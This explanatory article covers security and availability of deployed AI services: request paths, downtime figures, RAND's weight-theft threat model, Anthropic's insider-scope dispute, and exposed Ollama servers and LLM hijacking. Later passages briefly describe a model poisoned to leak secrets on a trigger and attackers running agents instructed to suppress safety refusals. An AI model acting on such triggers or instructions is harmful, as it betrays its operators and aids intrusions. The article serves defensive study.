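# Availability and attack surface in deployed AI services

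## What does a deployed AI service expose, and why must it stay reachable?

A deployed AI service is a trained artificial intelligence model that an organisation, the provider, runs on its own or rented computers so that other people can use it over a network. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are commercial examples, and many companies and universities run smaller services for their own staff. A user sends text (the prompt) to an endpoint, a network address where a program accepts requests, and gets a response. Often a customer's program sends the prompt instead, through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests from one program to another.

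The availability of a deployed AI service is the share of legitimate requests, or of time, for which it answers correctly and soon enough. Its attack surface is all the points at which someone can send data to it, take data out of it or change how it runs. The two are hard to separate, because a provider earns money only while strangers can reach the endpoint, and anyone who can reach it can also try to abuse it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, studied how to protect models from theft and noted that common uses need a model that is online nearly all the time, which limits how far a commercial provider can isolate it.

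### The path of one request

When an insurer uses a hosted model to summarise a claim letter, its program sends an encrypted request over the internet to a gateway. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes a large production service at Microsoft in which a gateway receives requests, a load balancer picks a machine with spare capacity, and an inference engine computes the response. Commercial services usually add a login check and safety filters.

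The gateway has to accept connections from anyone on the internet, because the software can't distinguish a customer from a stranger until it has read part of the request. The gateway shields everything behind it and holds the keys for the encrypted connection.

The service next authenticates the insurer's request. The request carries an API key, a long secret string that identifies the insurer's account, and the service looks up whether the key is valid and what it permits. This step protects customers' credentials, and through them their stored conversations and their bills. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), a guidance document for organisations that run AI systems, recommends such a check on every exposed API. But the check can also fail, and users who can't log in can't use the service even if the models are working. On 24 August 2026 Anthropic (2026) recorded two failures, of six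 and eight minutes, during which users had trouble logging in to its Claude website.

To protect computing time, a rate limiter then compares the account's recent use with its rate limit, a cap on how many requests or tokens one customer may use in a given time. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Safety filters, which are often small models themselves, then look for forbidden requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Anyone with a valid key can send text to these filters and see what gets through.

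The letter then reaches the inference server, the machine and software that hold the model and compute its responses. The server has loaded the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the provider. It also caches intermediate results from the prompt. The weights, the insurer's confidential letter and some very expensive processors are therefore all in one place while the software processes text that an outsider wrote. In a well-built service, that text reaches the server even though the outsider has no direct connection to it.

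The summary returns to the insurer through an output filter and then the gateway. Every response can leak data, so *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends that APIs return only what the task needs. Extra detail in a reply can help someone reconstruct the model or its training data.

### The parts that customers never see

The control plane, as Ranganathan and colleagues describe it, manages model settings, traffic routing and the deployment of engines. Customer requests don't pass through it, but anyone who gets into it can redirect traffic or change how the engines run. The service's operators are the people with legitimate privileged access, whether they work for the provider or for the company that hosts its machines. An attacker could get in through any of their accounts.

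Logs are also part of the attack surface. The same guidance sensibly advises organisations to record inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, but a provider that does so creates a second store of its customers' prompts. The deployment pipeline, the chain of automated steps that carries new code from the programmers to the running servers, is part of the surface too, because it writes to the machines that hold the weights.

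Connections to other companies extend the attack surface further and make the provider depend on those companies. In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported that its connector to Microsoft 365, which lets Claude work with a customer's mail and calendar, had returned errors for many requests over about a day because of a fault at Microsoft. Such a connector also needs permission to open the customer's mailbox, which makes it useful to a thief.

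A plain list of all these points would treat a public help page and an administrator's console alike. Security researchers have therefore proposed a weighted count. They list the entry points, where data comes in, the exit points, where data leaves, and the channels, such as network connections, over which an outsider can get at either. They then weight each item by the damage an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort of gaining its use, and add up the results, with separate totals for program functions, channels and stored data. In simplified form:

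attack surface = sum over all items of (potential damage ÷ effort)

Suppose the prompt endpoint has damage 2 and effort 1, and an administrator's console behind a private network has damage 60 and effort 10. Dividing damage by effort gives contributions of 2 and 6. A forgotten debugging interface on the inference server, with damage 60 and effort 1, contributes 60, so removing it cuts the total from 68 to 8. Because the inputs are guesses, the method is better for comparing two versions of one system than for grading a system.

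### What is particular to AI services

Much of this would hold for an online bank, but AI services differ in three ways, at least in degree. The plainest is the cost of a request. Under OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, a scheme for reserving capacity in advance, a unit of 50,000 tokens a minute for the model GPT-5.4 cost $300 a day, and each token the model writes counts as six that it reads. A request with 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out therefore counts as 7,000, so one unit covers about seven such requests a minute, at roughly three cents each if the customer uses it constantly. This is the price to the customer, not OpenAI's cost, but serving an ordinary web page costs a tiny fraction of it. A stolen API key is therefore valuable for the computing time alone, and an attacker needs comparatively few requests to fill the machines.

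Responses are also long and partly random. A model usually draws each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different text. A monitoring program therefore cannot simply compare the reply with a known correct one, and a filter cannot check it against a list of permitted replies. Because responses are long, a connection may have to stay open for minutes. Ranganathan and colleagues examined 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 and attributed about 60% to the inference engine. About 40% of those, or roughly a quarter of all the incidents, were timeouts.

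The last difference is that an AI service keeps its most valuable asset, the model's weights, on the machines that answer requests. A bank's web server can fetch one balance from a database on another machine, but an inference server, or a group of them working together, has to hold the weights in memory to produce even one word. RAND calls the weights an AI organisation's "crown jewels". It cites a reported training cost of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that generation costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only the computers and knowledge of the model's structure, which may be possible to infer from the weights. As a partial remedy, RAND suggests putting the weights behind an interface that lets software use them but resists copying, since most uses of a model do not require free read access to the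 full weights.

### How much downtime a percentage allows

Engineers calculate availability in two ways:

time-based availability = uptime ÷ (uptime + downtime)

request-based availability = successful requests ÷ all requests

A service with a 99.9% uptime target can be down for 8.76 hours a year, and one with a 99.99% target for 52.6 minutes, according to Google's *Availability Table*. In Google's *Embracing Risk*, the engineers prefer to count requests, because a service spread over the world is nearly always up somewhere. A service that receives 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 of them and still meet a 99.99% target. The two measures give different results when load varies. An hour's outage always removes 4.2% of a day's uptime, but if 10% of the day's requests arrive in that hour, 10% of them fail.

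Neither formula defines what counts as success. A model server can promptly return fluent nonsense with a status code that signals no error. Ranganathan and colleagues count invalid output and sudden slowness as types of failure, which fits the definition of availability used here better than checking only whether the machine replied.

Anthropic reported 99.46% availability for its API over the 90 days to 26 August 2026, or 11.7 hours of downtime. A 99.9% target would have allowed 2.2 hours. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) cites a lower figure for the spring, about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April, or about 20 hours of downtime, and describes this as substandard by the usual expectations of business customers. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% availability for its APIs between December 2025 and March 2026, equivalent to about 13 minutes of downtime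 per 90 days.

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the two companies. OpenAI warns that its figure is an aggregate over all customer tiers, models and types of error, and that an individual customer's experience may differ. An outage of one model among many would hardly move such an average, so it can understate some customers' downtime. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a working paper from the University of Cambridge, uses a register of outages compiled from status pages and other reports, and counts disruptions of one to 24 hours that affected software developers. Between January 2025 and October 2026 there were 175 at OpenAI, totalling 887 hours, and 303 at Anthropic, totalling 838 hours. Each total is between 5% and 6% of the period (somewhat less if incidents overlapped), so the companies are about level by this measure. But these hours include disruptions to only one model or feature, so they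 overstate most customers' downtime.

Each increase in availability costs much more than the last, up to 100 times as much according to Google's engineers. They advise providers to calculate first what the increase is worth. For a service with revenue of $1 million, going from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900 (0.09% of revenue) if all requests have equal value. OpenAI lets its customers choose how much availability to pay for. It contractually promises 99.9% on its Scale Tier and lists 99.5% for pay-as-you-go use, a difference of 35 hours a year. For newer models, OpenAI sells capacity that remains available at peak demand, as described in *Reserved Tier for API Customers*.

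### Why availability is a security goal

Security engineers traditionally name three goals: confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (nobody can alter data or software without permission) and availability. Most outages look like accidents, so availability may seem an odd goal for security. Among disruptions in Wu's register for which vendors stated a cause, 27% came from a cloud company the vendor depended on, 20% from a change to software or settings, 19% from overload, 15% from bugs and 14% from network routing. Deliberate attack is not among these causes. But vendors leave out the cause in 95% of their reports, and the other 5% may well be unrepresentative.

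The better reason for including availability is that an attacker can cause several of these failures on purpose, and the customer's loss is the same either way. Wu has some evidence on the size of that loss. Ethereum, a public blockchain, records new trading programs as they are released and the trades that existing ones make. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of addresses releasing a new trading program of the relevant kind fell to 0.67 of its usual level (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.92). Existing programs kept trading as before. This is one working paper about an unusual occupation, and the blockchain does not show who was using which AI service. The fall over four days was about 15%, which is only just distinguishable from zero. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if people write their code with AI help and stop when they lose it.

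Availability does not always come first. Google's engineers compare an address book that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. They would take the whole second service down until they had fixed it.

### Measures that conflict and measures that serve both

An open port, a numbered channel on which a machine accepts connections, is the simplest example of the conflict between availability and security. Customers need it and attackers can use it, so closing it shuts out both. An extra copy of the weights in another building keeps the service running when the first building loses power, but it also gives a thief another place to try. A RAND table of security controls includes both regular backups of the weights and isolated storage. It lists backups as a protection against theft, which is odd because a backup helps an organisation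 recover from damage but does nothing to stop a thief, who could steal the backup itself.

Repairing a service quickly can conflict with protecting its integrity. About 28% of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied needed a hotfix, an urgent change to the running software. Each extra approval required before a hotfix makes it harder to slip in malicious code but also prolongs the outage.

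Other measures improve both security and availability. Removing an unused interface leaves one less thing to be attacked or break. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* also advises disabling hardware communication functions that a machine does not need. Checking the weights against a stored digital fingerprint before loading them reveals both tampering and accidental corruption; invalid weights are among the faults in the Microsoft classification. Similarly, an alarm on unexpected settings changes can catch both an attacker's changes and the well-intentioned ones that start many outages. Separating endpoints helps contain faults and can also slow an intruder. About 96% of the Microsoft incidents affected a single endpoint.

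Rate limits belong partly to each group. They keep any one customer, honest or not, from using up the machines the others depend on, and they slow anyone trying to extract a lot from the model. But they do this by refusing requests, some of them legitimate. In five of the 156 incidents, the recorded error was HTTP 429, the standard code for "too many requests".

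## Who might attack it, from outside and from inside?

Some attackers of a deployed AI service know only the address of its public endpoint, while others have a badge that opens the server room. A measure that stops one kind may not stop the other, so security teams begin with a threat model, a description of who might attack, with what resources and for what purpose. Later work on AI security builds on the threat model in RAND's 2024 study. That threat model covers the theft, copying and imitation of weights, but not the misuse of a customer's legitimate access or attacks on availability, such as flooding the endpoint with requests.

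### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Each is a method that brings an attacker closer to the weights or helps exfiltrate them (move them out of the system that holds them). RAND included a method if it found that someone had used it in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented considered it new but likely, or if several experts testified to nonpublic uses.

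Of the 38 methods, 15 are ordinary computer intrusion, in four categories: running unauthorised code, abusing existing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a less protected copy of the weights. Five are specific to AI. The other 18 involve wiretaps and similar access to private networks and signals (three), physical access ranging from a planted device to a military takeover (seven), suppliers (three), and human intelligence, including bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired (five).

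Only three of the 38 methods have to go through the interface that customers use. They are prompts that make the server run an attacker's code; model extraction, which reconstructs the weights from responses; and distillation, which trains another model on the responses to give it similar abilities. Several other methods can use that interface, for example by exploiting a flaw in the gateway's software. The 15 methods in the categories of burglary, bribery and corrupt suppliers don't need it.

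Some of the methods are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

### Five sizes of attacker

How many of these methods an organisation has to worry about depends on who wants its model. RAND sorts attacks by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match five capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, so a system at SL3 can probably stop an operation at OC3. The table condenses the definitions, which are reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect research techniques.

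| Capacity | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, stronger groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, or an insider | $1 million | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
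| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

The largest budget is a million times the smallest, and each covers one operation, not the attacker's whole organisation. A state agency that already owns the tools may spend far less on an attack than the tools would cost to build. RAND also defines the highest level more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacks in question, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them.

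Insiders fit this scale badly. Each capacity is supposed to include everything below it, but a disgruntled researcher has much less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate and much more access. RAND puts both in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same. The measures only partly overlap, so SL3 contains both sets. SL2 does not cover insiders at all, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

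RAND turned attackers' capacities into requirements by identifying the weakest attacker who could feasibly use each method, placing the countermeasure at the matching level, and then adjusting the result with its experts. SL1 and SL2 are mostly basic good practice, such as updating software promptly, requiring a second login factor, and keeping weights on servers and off laptops. SL3 focuses more on shrinking the attack surface. Few people may work with the weights, and only through a copy-resistant interface. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". SL4 adds hardware limits on the rate of output, and confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide data from a machine's own administrators during processing. SL5 requires a completely isolated network for weights outside production use, and eight independent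 layers of security, compared with two at SL3.

At SL5, security also takes clear priority over availability. The rules would forbid engineers from connecting a device to the isolated network even to fix a critical production fault. RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024 and thought providers would need further research before they could serve customers from such a system.

### How good are the estimates?

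The feasibility scores behind these levels are expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people (its conclusion says 31), of whom 14 worked at companies developing the most capable models, 12 came from government and the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialised in insider threats. The experts scored the feasibility of the methods for each capacity from 1 (low) to 5 (high), then saw tentative results and suggested corrections. RAND then held workshops where they could argue in person. Most commented on only a minority of the methods. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND published a rough "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average.

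A score represents the rough likelihood that one operation by the most capable attacker in its category would bring that attacker closer to the weights of an average technology company with SL1 protection. It is not a yearly risk or the chance of stealing a model from a well-defended provider. RAND does not convert scores into percentages. For illustration, if 20 teams each independently ran one operation with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

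The experts largely agreed about ordinary computer intrusion and about the weaker attackers. They differed widely on physical access, suppliers, spies and wiretaps. They differed especially on side-channel attacks, which read secrets from signs such as a machine's timing or radio emissions, and on large stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws the vendor does not yet know about. Most thought nobody could be confident about AI-specific methods. Some believed SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Because their views varied so much, a middle value for OC4 or OC5 is weak evidence.

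The scores could be biased in either direction. RAND disregarded claims that existing evidence contradicted. A known attack can disprove an expert's claim that a method is infeasible, but evidence against an exaggerated claim is much harder to find. But many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND thinks it prudent to allow for underestimates, which seems right for state attackers.

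Comparisons between attackers are probably more reliable than any single score. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for every capacity up to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ran a similar exercise with 20 experts and 44 methods, and found that some methods were feasible even for amateurs. These included exposed credentials, badly configured systems and social engineering (tricking staff), which succeed because the defender makes a mistake. The scores do not carry over directly to weights, because the exercise covered research techniques, which can leak in a conversation while weights cannot. But a password left in public code works just as well on a server that holds weights.

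### Which attackers need the public endpoint?

Operational capacity measures how strong an attacker is but not where the attacker starts, which may matter more to a provider weighing availability against security. The following table therefore groups adversaries by the interface they use and shows what closing the public endpoint would achieve against each group, though the provider would lose its business by closing it.

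| Adversary | Interface used | Asset sought | Would closing the public endpoint stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous outsider | Public gateway, login page, any port left open by mistake | Free computing time, an outage, a first foothold | Mostly, but not if an internal port is also open |
| Paying customer | Prompt endpoint, with a valid key | The model's abilities, forbidden help | Yes |
| Thief of a customer's credentials | The same endpoint, or the customer's account pages | Computing time at the victim's expense, stored conversations | Yes, if the account pages close too |
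| State service | Any of the others, plus suppliers, wiretaps and zero-days | Weights, the conversations of particular people | No |
| Provider's employee | Internal tools, control plane, code repositories | Weights, logs, customers' data | No |
| Hosting company's employee | The machines themselves and the host's management tools | Weights and prompts in memory | No |
| Malware on an inference server | The server's memory and its outgoing connections | Weights, prompts, control of the machine | Partly: it could no longer hide data in responses to customers, but other connections remain |

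Somebody has to plant malware, so it isn't a separate party, but it has its own row because it starts behind the gateway, the login check and the rate limiter. A server with no public address can still run malware that arrived in a software update.

Closing the endpoint would shut out most anonymous attackers, abusive customers and API key thieves. It would do little to stop states, employees and the host's staff, who have better routes to the weights. These categories can also overlap, since a state service can open a customer account and bribe an engineer in the same operation. This is why RAND warns that extra protection against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

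RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant danger but disagreed about how many people should be able to access the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Keeping a service available day and night probably raises the number, because it requires people on call who can repair the machines that hold the weights.

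### Whom Anthropic's standard covers

Anthropic has stated publicly which attackers it tries to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is a voluntary commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company applied a stricter set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It did this as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The main worry was that a model might significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

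The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights. It covers hacktivists (hackers with political aims), criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-days. Anthropic excludes these attackers on the grounds that the model should not meaningfully increase the harm they can do. The boundary falls roughly between OC3 and OC4 on RAND's scale.

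A footnote then excludes many employees. Anthropic treats someone with no permanent or temporary access to systems that process model weights as a basic insider, who is in scope. A sophisticated insider has permanent access to such systems or can request temporary access, and is out of scope, as is any insider whom a state has compromised. "Sophisticated" therefore refers to access, not skill. An accountant is in scope, but an engineer who maintains the inference servers is not. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to withstand insiders with significant access, such as a senior researcher.

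Anthropic (2026) dates this exclusion to 14 May 2025 in its log of changes to the policy. Before then, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The argument about states does not justify the wider exclusion, because an engineer might steal the weights and sell them to the kind of group the standard exists to stop.

Although such an engineer is out of scope, some of Anthropic's ASL-3 measures can hinder one as well as an outside attacker. Two-party authorization requires a second person to approve a sensitive action, and egress limits cap how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. Anthropic does not promise that these measures are enough to stop such an engineer.

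### Do a hosting company's staff count as insiders?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run Claude in their data centres, so copies of the weights sit on machines that Anthropic does not own. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs and approval steps for access to deployed models, and protection against insider threats.

Oliver Habryka argued that this was not enough in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong published the day Anthropic announced its hosting partnership with Microsoft. He reasoned that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promises protection against corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for teams at the company's hosts. An executive at a host could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to a machine that holds the weights. A competent team could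 then extract them, because it is extremely hard to protect a running machine's memory from someone who has the machine.

Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He guessed a 50% chance that one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would, within a year, consider trying to steal a competitor's weights worth the risk. One critic, Max Hodak, replied that the theft would be a serious crime and that the host would lose far more than it could gain from the weights.

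Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that the threat was out of scope because of the May 2025 change. He argued that an insider can work for another company, and cited a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that seemed to support this. The two replies are compatible, since a host can have every required control and still employ people whose attacks are outside the standard's scope.

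Habryka objected that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own people, and that the policy lists "internal employees". He estimated that the wider reading excludes 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought fewer people would meet the definition at partner companies than inside Anthropic.

The disagreement depended on the footnote's test for a sophisticated insider, which is access to "systems that process model weights". A data-centre manager at Amazon could well have that access. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and did not know why the wording was different. His narrower test keeps the number of excluded people small, but Habryka pointed out that it also weakens his defence. Under that test, a manager who can get to the machine but isn't authorised to access the weights is not a sophisticated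 insider, so the exclusion does not apply.

The remaining factual question is whether the manager could get the weights out. Karnofsky guessed, without confidence, that it would be quite difficult. Another commenter pointed to Amazon's Nitro servers, whose design gives no Amazon employee a way to read customers' data, and to a review by the security firm NCC Group that found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long history of breaking its security, and that Anthropic had published a paper on the protections data centres would need against them. Nobody in the discussion offered a test of a machine that runs Claude.

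Habryka has the better case on the wording, because "internal employees" is an odd way to describe Amazon's employees. It is much less clear how much danger follows from this. Another objection in the thread may matter more in practice, namely that criminals typically get in by hacking an insider and using that person's access. If Anthropic does not claim to withstand the misuse of an engineer's access, it is hard to see how it can fully claim to withstand organised crime. RAND similarly notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as them.

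### What changed in 2026

Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification in the next version of the policy. That version, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. In announcing it, Anthropic (2026) separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and cited RAND's view of SL5 to illustrate how much may be beyond one company. It moved its concrete security plans into a roadmap of public goals and will grade its own progress on them. These goals are not hard commitments, so a critic can no longer accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise if it misses one. Anthropic did not explain, in the announcement or in its log of later changes (which runs to version 3.3 of 26 May 2026), how the new policy treats insiders or the staff of hosting companies.

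One of the roadmap's goals is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". A model can be considered an insider because it can have an employee's access. Anthropic, for example, has used Claude to help review routine changes to its code, especially in less sensitive files. A model in such a position could do damage by accident or on someone else's behalf. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how a coding assistant with broad access might show restricted information to staff without clearance, and how an attacker might poison a model's training data so that the model leaks secrets when it meets a certain trigger. The comparison with employees is imperfect. Dismissal and prison deter people but have no obvious counterpart for a model. However, a company can record everything a model reads and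 writes at work, which few employees would accept.

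## What happens to model servers left open to the internet?

Many organisations run models themselves instead of buying access from a commercial provider. Ollama is a free program that downloads a model with public weights and serves it from a laptop or a rented machine, and vLLM does the same for many users at once. A self-hosted server lacks a large provider's gateway, login check and safety filters unless somebody adds them. Anyone who can connect to an Ollama server without these protections can do nearly everything its owner can do through the same port.

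### Why servers end up exposed

LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*, a report by a company that scans the internet for open services, describes the usual mistake. A developer follows the quick-start guide, wants to reach the model from a second machine, and changes one setting so that Ollama accepts connections from any network. Ollama gives no warning. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead describes Ollama as public by default. Both accounts can be right, because Ollama's container version (a package with everything the program needs) accepts connections from any network from the start. People also assume that outsiders can't reach a "local" service, and forget that container software or a router may forward its port.

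Ollama has no login of its own. Users asked for one in October 2023. In September 2024, Ollama's founder turned down working code for a login and recommended using a proxy, a separate program that checks each request before passing it on. LeakIX calls this negligence and points to databases with the same history. In January 2017, attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms, and MongoDB eventually changed its defaults.

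The Ollama team argues that organisations authenticate users in many different ways and that a proxy can handle all of them. That's true, but requiring a simple key by default wouldn't prevent anyone from adding a proxy. LeakIX goes too far when it says that nobody uses a proxy, because a scan for open servers can't count the servers that a proxy hides.

Other programs do offer a login, but Hou and colleagues note that it is often off by default or poorly documented. This matters most for test servers, which hold nothing worth stealing at first, so nobody secures them. Then someone connects one to company documents and adds an API key, and it becomes a permanent service with its original settings. Hou and colleagues found that more than 210,000 of the services they counted had no valid domain name, which they attribute partly to unfinished set-ups.

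### How many servers are open?

Published counts of model servers open to the internet range from about 1,100 to 320,000. Hou and colleagues queried FOFA, a search engine that indexes devices on the internet, and sent test requests to a sample of the results. Cisco, which makes network equipment, used a similar search engine, Shodan, and sent a trivial question to each server it found. LeakIX ran its own scanner. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a count by researchers at Mysterium VPN, which sells private network connections.

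| Scan | Date | What it counted | Total | How many were usable or protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | 15 tools, including chat pages and programming notebooks | 320,102, of which 155,423 Ollama | 80% of sampled Ollama servers answered without a login, and under 3% of vLLM servers |
| Cisco | 2025 | Ollama servers in Shodan's index | 1,139 | 214 answered with a live model |
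| LeakIX | February 2026 | Ollama servers with no login | 12,269 | All open; about 1,000 ran a version with a known serious flaw |
| Mysterium VPN, in Paganini | September 2026 | Exposed AI endpoints | 36,769 | 2% had a login gate at the web (HTTP) level |

The largest total is the easiest to misread, partly because it includes 37,242 copies of Open WebUI, a chat page that organisations often put in front of Ollama. Only 2 of the 381 copies that Hou and colleagues sampled answered a request without a login. Multiplying each tool's answer rate by its total gives about 133,000 services that would have answered without a login, 94% of them Ollama. The total may also contain duplicates, since two network addresses accounted for 6,206 "instances" under a single domain name. The researchers attribute these to mass-produced hosting, but they could also be decoys.

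A response from a server does not prove that a stranger can use every function. About 28% of sampled Ollama servers responded to the function that deletes a model, but the researchers sent only read-only requests, so they did not show that a deletion would have worked. For text generation, which is what a freeloader wants, 57% responded, or roughly 89,000 servers if the sample was representative. Cisco found a working model on only 19% of the servers in its study. The other 81% had no model loaded, but an outsider could still have uploaded one.

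Cisco's total is low mainly because its tool was a proof of concept that could find only servers Shodan had indexed, mostly on standard ports. The tool also treated the signature of Uvicorn, a web server for Python programs, as a sign of Ollama. Ollama itself does not use Uvicorn, so some of the hits may have been other software.

Only the Ollama counts measure roughly the same thing, and even they can't show a trend. The counts were about 125,000 answering servers in April 2025 and 12,269 in February 2026, but a different search method could easily produce that tenfold difference. The Mysterium figure covers a wider class of software, and a program with no access control at the web level may still check for a key itself before accepting prompts. Comparisons within one study are more reliable. In the 2025 sample, Ollama servers answered requests from strangers about 29 times as often as vLLM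 servers did.

### Who connects to them?

Researchers study attackers by setting up honeypots, decoys that imitate an open server and record every visitor. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* covers 91,403 sessions on Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of them, or 88%, in eleven days from 28 December. They sent harmless prompts, such as "hi" and a question about the number of US states, to more than 73 model endpoints, apparently to find badly configured proxies that would pass requests to a paid commercial model. Both addresses had previously been used to exploit other software, and GreyNoise judged that a professional was using them to build a list of targets.

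Another campaign in the same data tried to make servers connect to outside machines. The company thought it probably came from security researchers or bug bounty hunters, so the 91,403 sessions are not a count of attackers or break-ins.

Amazon runs a much larger network of decoys, MadPot. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. Attempts against other technologies rose by about 80%. The median time between switching on a new decoy and the first AI exploit fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, and the shortest was 87 seconds.

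More than 70% of the AI exploits Amazon identified in 2026 were new to its data, so part of the rise may come from Amazon getting better at recognising them. Extra decoys alone can't explain the rise, since they would also have raised the count for other technologies. The 6.2 million in a quarter is still only about 34 in every million of the hostile interactions MadPot records, which total about 2 billion a day.

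Criminals also attack AI servers to get into their owners' cloud accounts. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) describes a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, that finds targets through Shodan searches for Ollama, Open WebUI and similar tools. It collects the passwords and keys that each machine uses to reach its owner's cloud account. The operator's control panel listed 3,811 keys to Amazon's cloud, but its figures were inconsistent, with two different counts of active bots and a daily total larger than the all-time total. In traffic measured by the researchers who found the botnet, more than half of its exploit attempts targeted Docker and Jenkins, two ordinary tools for running and building software. Under 1% targeted MCP (Model Context Protocol) servers, which let AI models use outside tools.

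An open application may expose more than its model. Intruder, a security company, found over 90 open chatbot and workflow systems in sectors including government and finance. An outsider could have changed these systems' instructions and so altered the answers other users received. Attackers can also tie up the processors with requests that require a lot of computation.

### Stolen access as a product

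A thief can use a stolen API key or an open server to run a chatbot business without paying for the model. In 2024 the security company Permiso published a key to a decoy Amazon account on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*, attackers tried the key within minutes. Heavy use began about 40 days later, with more than 75,000 prompts in two days. Most were sexual roleplay with many different characters, which suggested that the thief was running a service for many users, possibly paying ones. At three cents a request, the figure calculated earlier for a different model, those two days would have cost the account's owner about $2,250.

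Amazon had warned Permiso about the published key on the day it appeared, so an attentive owner could have cancelled it long before the heavy use began. The decoy also provides more evidence about how stolen access is used than about whether it is sold. In a case that the security company Sysdig observed, an intruder went from a leaked cloud key to full administrator rights in under ten minutes and then began using the victim's models. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* likewise mentions resale only as a possibility in that case.

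By 2026, some thieves were using other people's models to run attacks. Between March and May, Zenity (2026) caught three operators using its decoy servers to supply the model for their AI agents, programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions. Two were running automated tools for breaking into computers, and the third was studying how websites worked with an agent whose instructions were meant to suppress safety refusals. The owner of a real server used this way pays for the computing, and the victim of an attack may trace it back to that owner.

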